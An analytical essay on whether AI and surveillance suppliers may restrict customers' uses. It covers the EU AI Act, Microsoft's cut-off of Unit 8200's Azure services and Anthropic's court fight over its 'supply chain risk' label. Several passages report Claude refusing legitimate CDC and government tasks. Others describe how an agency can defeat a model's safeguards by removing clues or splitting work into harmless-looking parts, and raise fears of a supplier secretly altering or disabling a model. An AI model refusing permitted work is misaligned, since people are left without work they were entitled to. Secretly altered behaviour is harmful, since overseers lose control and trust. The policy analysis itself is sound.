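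The EU AI Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). But the Act does not yet require providers of police face recognition to plan for foreseeable misuse. Until it does, other law matters more, such as data protection law and, in Germany, the 2023 constitutional judgment on police data analysis.

### Can a system be unlawful in itself?

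Pitt could accept most of these rules, because they do not require anyone to believe that a system can be wrong in itself. The law on complicity can make a supplier guilty for selling lice poison, a product with a legitimate use. The Guiding Principles concern what companies do and whom they deal with. High-risk duties depend on the purpose someone assigns to a system, so the same code can be subject to them in a police station but not in a warehouse. The ban on live face recognition covers only its use by or for the police, so a company may still sell the cameras and software.

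The ban on scraping faces is different because it also covers selling the system. It applies before any officer has run a search, whatever the customer's intentions. Pitt could reply that selling is still something people do, and that lawmakers also ban machine guns because misuse is too likely, not because guns have values. That explanation works well for the ban on reading emotions at work, where the safety exception suggests that lawmakers weighed good uses against bad ones. It works less well for scraping, because the wrong to the people in the photographs happens when the software works as designed, and a later search that catches a murderer does not change that. This comes close to Miller's principle that an artifact embodies a value if some of its features have no other reasonable justification.

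The new ban on sexual images is closest to Klenk's account of affordances because it holds providers responsible for what their design makes likely. It covers a provider that never intended such images if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make them a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken adequate precautions. A customer breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making them.

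EU lawmakers have not written a similar rule for police search platforms, where it would be harder to apply. Software can often recognise a sexual image from the image itself and refuse to produce it. The result of a number-plate search does not show whether the search was improper, so the supplier would have to judge the officer's reasons.

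## Who should set the limits on use

A developer that is accountable for foreseeable misuse needs a way to prevent it. Developers usually rely on use restrictions, which are limits on what customers may do with a product, set by contract or by technical design. These limits are hardest to enforce and to justify when the customer is a state whose security services work in secret.

### What a restriction can enforce

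The easiest restriction to impose is a contract term. The customer promises not to use the product in certain ways, and the supplier can sue or stop supplying if the customer breaks the promise. But the supplier first has to learn of the breach. Campaigners could study how police used Flock's cameras because the campaigners obtained the search logs, whereas an intelligence agency's logs are classified. Even a supplier that learns of a breach may be unable to prove it. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to settle a contract dispute between the government and two makers of a stealth aircraft, because a trial would have exposed military secrets. A ban can still have some effect inside the agency, because lawyers can cite it and a whistleblower can point to the exact promise that officials broke.

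Technical blocks work even if the supplier never learns what the customer is doing. A search program can require a case number while running on computers with no outside connection. But a block can respond only to the information it receives. If an agency asks an AI model to summarise 500 phone transcripts, the model can't determine whether the callers are foreign officers or ordinary citizens unless the transcripts reveal it, and the agency can remove the clues or divide the job into harmless-looking parts.

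Blocks also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude, an AI model made by the US company Anthropic, refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency. Judge Rita Lin describes the episode in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a stricter block would cause more such refusals, just as a looser matching threshold flags more innocent people.

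Monitoring could catch misuse that blocks miss, but a state will rarely let a private company watch its intelligence staff. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't read the scores. A government inspector with security clearance could read them, which would protect classified information but leave the government checking itself.

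Withdrawing the system is the strongest measure a supplier can take, but one that has handed over a copy instead of hosting the system can only refuse to supply the next version.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system took in millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. Because it kept the calls of people nobody suspected, officers who later became interested in someone could listen to that person's earlier calls.

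In May 2025 Microsoft announced that a review of its work for the Israeli military had found no evidence that the military had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza, though it added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. After the Guardian's report, it ordered another review. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that this review had found evidence for parts of the report, and that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

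The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. They did not open the stored files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records showed that the ministry was using AI services as well as Azure storage in the Netherlands, where the Guardian had located the recordings. Smith acknowledged that the reporters had sources with information that Microsoft could not access.

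A supplier can therefore learn a good deal without reading a customer's data. A storage bill doesn't show that a file contains a phone call, but the Guardian reported up to 8,000 terabytes of recordings, and a supplier could reasonably ask an intelligence customer what it stores on that scale. Microsoft had these records all along. If developers are judged by what they could easily have learned, Microsoft's ignorance before August is only a partial excuse, although the records would have meant much less to anyone who didn't know what to look for.

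The withdrawal had a limited effect. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services, and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, apparently planning to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped taking part in the surveillance, but it couldn't delete the calls or stop the unit from collecting more.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

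Anthropic had much less control over its customer than Microsoft did. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, with the defence department doing so mainly through Palantir. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision. Lin found that these bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model it had delivered.

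In autumn 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to remove most of its limits but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

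Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that bars a company from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

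Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

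### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The courts ruled within a month of each other and reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
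| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | The same, or extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion lawful, by 2–1 |

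Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. In court the government dropped most of that argument, conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model, and relied instead on a loss of trust. Lin noted that Michael had blamed the rising risk partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and concluded that the government had retaliated against speech that the First Amendment protects. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the department could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

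In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Katsas assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had also argued that it has no kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the reply was that the company shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department can't keep using old models that are "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas took seriously Hegseth's warning that important operations could fail if "overly constrained AI models" shut down unexpectedly.

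According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" to mean arranging or controlling something skilfully. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that nearby words such as "sabotage" limit it to subversive acts carried out by deception. She objected that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce its terms becomes a security risk, and whoever replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's demands or face the same label. CCIA represents technology companies, so it has an interest in this objection, but the objection follows directly from the majority's definition.

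The two courts can both be right about what their statutes mean, but their accounts of why the government acted conflict. The 2018 wording is broader, and Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. On the government's motive, Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's argument from timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January. But Anthropic's bans had also been in place for two years, during which the department cleared the company for top secret work. So neither the speech nor the bans had provoked the government before February, when Anthropic publicly refused a direct demand. Timing alone can't show whether the refusal or the publicity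 mattered more. The reference to the press in Michael's memorandum is the best evidence for Lin's view.

The majority's case is weak where it connects the evidence to the dispute. Katsas relied on refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude, which had stopped some government users from completing tasks, but the bans in dispute existed only in the contract. The link between them is a prediction that a company this committed to its terms might train them into a later version. That could happen, but Lin found that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it, and the government did not explain in its record why such tests would miss the change.

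On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because the full court has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still undecided when that article appeared on 20 November. For now, Anthropic remains excluded under the 2018 law, although it won under the other law.

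### The case for leaving it to governments

The democratic argument against restrictions like Anthropic's is that a company that can forbid a lawful use decides a question of national defence for which the public can't hold it to account. Voters can remove a government, legislators can cut its budget and judges can stop it from breaking the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's directors. Hegseth described such restrictions as seizing "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer makes the point more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that becomes essential to a mission while reserving control over lawful uses.

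Michael described something close to this when he said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. If that is accurate, officers in an emergency might have had to wait for a company's permission, which is a much more serious intrusion than a rule everybody knew in advance.

A refusal amounts to a veto only if the customer can't go elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If so, Anthropic's refusal denied the department one model and prevented nothing. Critics of restrictions can argue that refusing is pointless because a rival will supply the system, or that refusing usurps the government's authority, but each argument undermines the other. The concern about a veto is strongest when one supplier is far ahead of the rest, and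 Hegseth did praise Claude's "exquisite capabilities".

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, reaches a similar conclusion about the military for a different reason. In *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says there was 'never a sense'* (Mathews, 2026), Karp said the department should have "wide license" to use AI because China, Russia and Iran will build AI weapons anyway. If they wouldn't, Karp would favour very heavy legal constraints. But Karp was "very sympathetic" to arguments against using these products inside the United States, and proposed that Silicon Valley companies form a consortium to set limits for domestic agencies.

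Karp's argument differs from the democratic one, which holds that elected governments alone should set the limits. The FBI and ICE answer to the same president and Congress as the military, so anyone who accepts the democratic argument must reject Karp's consortium. Karp bases his position on the foreign threat, and it permits the kind of limit that Hegseth condemned as long as the customer works domestically. A consortium that took this position seriously would have to consider ELITE, the Palantir tool that ICE uses to find people to deport.

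Karp also said that the department had no plans to use AI for domestic surveillance. If so, Anthropic's ban would have restricted it very little. But the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned the appeals judges of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. On this view, the department objected less to these two bans than to a supplier that might add others later.

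### The case for letting suppliers refuse

The democratic argument assumes that "lawful" is a meaningful limit. Amodei replies that the law was written when surveillance was harder. Since 2018, US police have generally needed a warrant to get a week or more of somebody's location records from a phone company, but federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. Until recently, the cost of reading such data limited what agencies could do with it. If an analyst at $50 an hour spent an hour a month on each of 260 million American adults, the bill would be $13 billion a month. If an AI model did the same work for ten cents a person, a hypothetical but plausible price, the bill would be $26 million. An agency could afford to examine everyone only at the second price, even if the law were the same in both cases.

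Secrecy makes the problem worse, because the officials who want to run a programme may also be the first to decide whether it is legal. For years the NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with repeated approval from a court that met in secret. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it. Until that ruling, a supplier with an "any lawful use" contract would have had no ground to object.

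These are good reasons to want stricter limits, but they don't show that companies should write them. A company can loosen its terms without asking anyone, as Anthropic did for its national security customers. It can also choose whom to protect. Anthropic's surveillance ban covers Americans but not a French citizen whose calls the NSA intercepts. Microsoft's principle covers civilians everywhere, but it had little effect until reporters found out what was on the servers.

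Voting doesn't protect everyone. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in Israeli elections, and foreigners can't vote in American ones. When a state watches people outside its electorate, the public it is supposed to answer to doesn't include the people with the most to lose. Treaties and foreign courts could help them, but a supplier's refusal is often a more immediate obstacle, though not a very large one. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap because it exempts systems that serve only military or national security purposes.

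The argument from conscience doesn't depend on companies having better judgment than governments. People generally think that an engineer may decline to build something she believes is wrong, even if it is legal and the government wants it. A company doesn't have a conscience in the way an engineer does, but its owners and staff do, and when they refuse a job together they are doing what each could do alone. This right to refuse doesn't entitle a company to keep a contract, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But it does count against punishing a company that refuses, which is the main objection to barring military contractors from buying anything from Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence.

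The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Both Thayer and Lin accept that a company may turn down the government's business, and neither side defends a supplier that secretly disables a system during an operation. They disagree about whether a company may sell with conditions attached. The United States itself attaches conditions when it sells weapons, restricting what even democratic allies may do with them. A defender of the democratic argument can reply that American voters can punish a bad arms policy but not a company's bad usage policy.

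That reply is a reason to hold company conditions to a stricter standard, not to forbid them. Conditions are easiest to defend if the supplier publishes them, the customer accepts them before relying on the product, and the supplier can't interrupt its use. Anthropic's two bans met that standard, but the phone call for exceptions, as Michael described it, did not. A legislature could improve on both by setting the limits in law and giving an independent inspector access to the records. Without outside checks, a public ban depends on the agency's honesty, whoever wrote it.

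### Does either side assume neutrality?

The demand for "any lawful use" looks like instrumentalism, since it leaves the choice of ends to the department. Yet the government's case against Anthropic depended on the view that an AI model can carry its maker's values. Michael's memorandum warned of "hidden biases", and the government told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". The democratic argument becomes stronger if AI models are value-laden, because it then matters more who chooses their values.

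Anthropic's bans don't depend on rejecting the idea that tools are neutral either. A shop that considers knives neutral can still refuse to sell one to a man who has said he plans to commit murder. Amodei's claim that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons was about accuracy. Only the way Anthropic trains Claude commits the company to the view that an artifact can carry values.

Palantir's position is harder to classify. In April 2026 the company posted a 22-point summary of Karp's book. According to DW's *Palantir* (2026), the company held that AI weapons will certainly exist, and that the question is "who will build them and for what purpose". Pitt could agree, since on this view the values lie with the builders and their purposes, and the weapons are neutral. But Palantir also wrote that Silicon Valley owes the country a "moral debt", so it doesn't claim to be neutral between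 buyers.

### Is a model that refuses still a tool?

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told the D.C. Circuit that the company trains Claude to follow principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. Anthropic sets these out in a document it calls a constitution. Amodei describes the result as an "identity, character, values, and personality". People don't usually describe tools this way, but the description comes from a company with an interest in presenting its product as principled.

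A tool can refuse some uses and still be a tool. Many colour photocopiers refuse to copy banknotes, but nobody thinks they object to forgery. They recognise a pattern and stop. Claude differs because its developers train it to interpret requests and weigh considerations against each other, rather than only giving it a list of forbidden requests, so they can't say in advance exactly which requests it will refuse. On Swoboda and Lauwaert's account, a model that ranks its options partly by their effect on privacy embodies privacy as a value, whereas the copier merely acts in line with the law on forgery.

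Claude resembles an employee in some ways, but not in the ways that matter for responsibility. A clerk who refuses to run an improper search can explain the decision to a judge, appeal to a union or resign. An AI model can produce an explanation, but nobody can discipline it, and the next version may behave differently because its developer changed the training. Claude is still a tool in the sense that organisations buy it and use it for their own ends, but its developers built their judgment into it, and they are the ones who can be asked to defend it.

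Removing Anthropic's refusals wouldn't produce a model without values. Lin noted that language models can reflect mistaken judgments in their training data, whatever their developers intend. A model that accepted every lawful request would also have to either judge what was lawful or take the user's word for it. Training it to take the user's word puts obedience ahead of the interests of the people it is helping to watch. Pitt could insist that this priority is the department's and not the software's, and the department might have good reasons for it. But if a model does the work of many analysts, whoever trains it also decides how much of the analysts' power to object remains.
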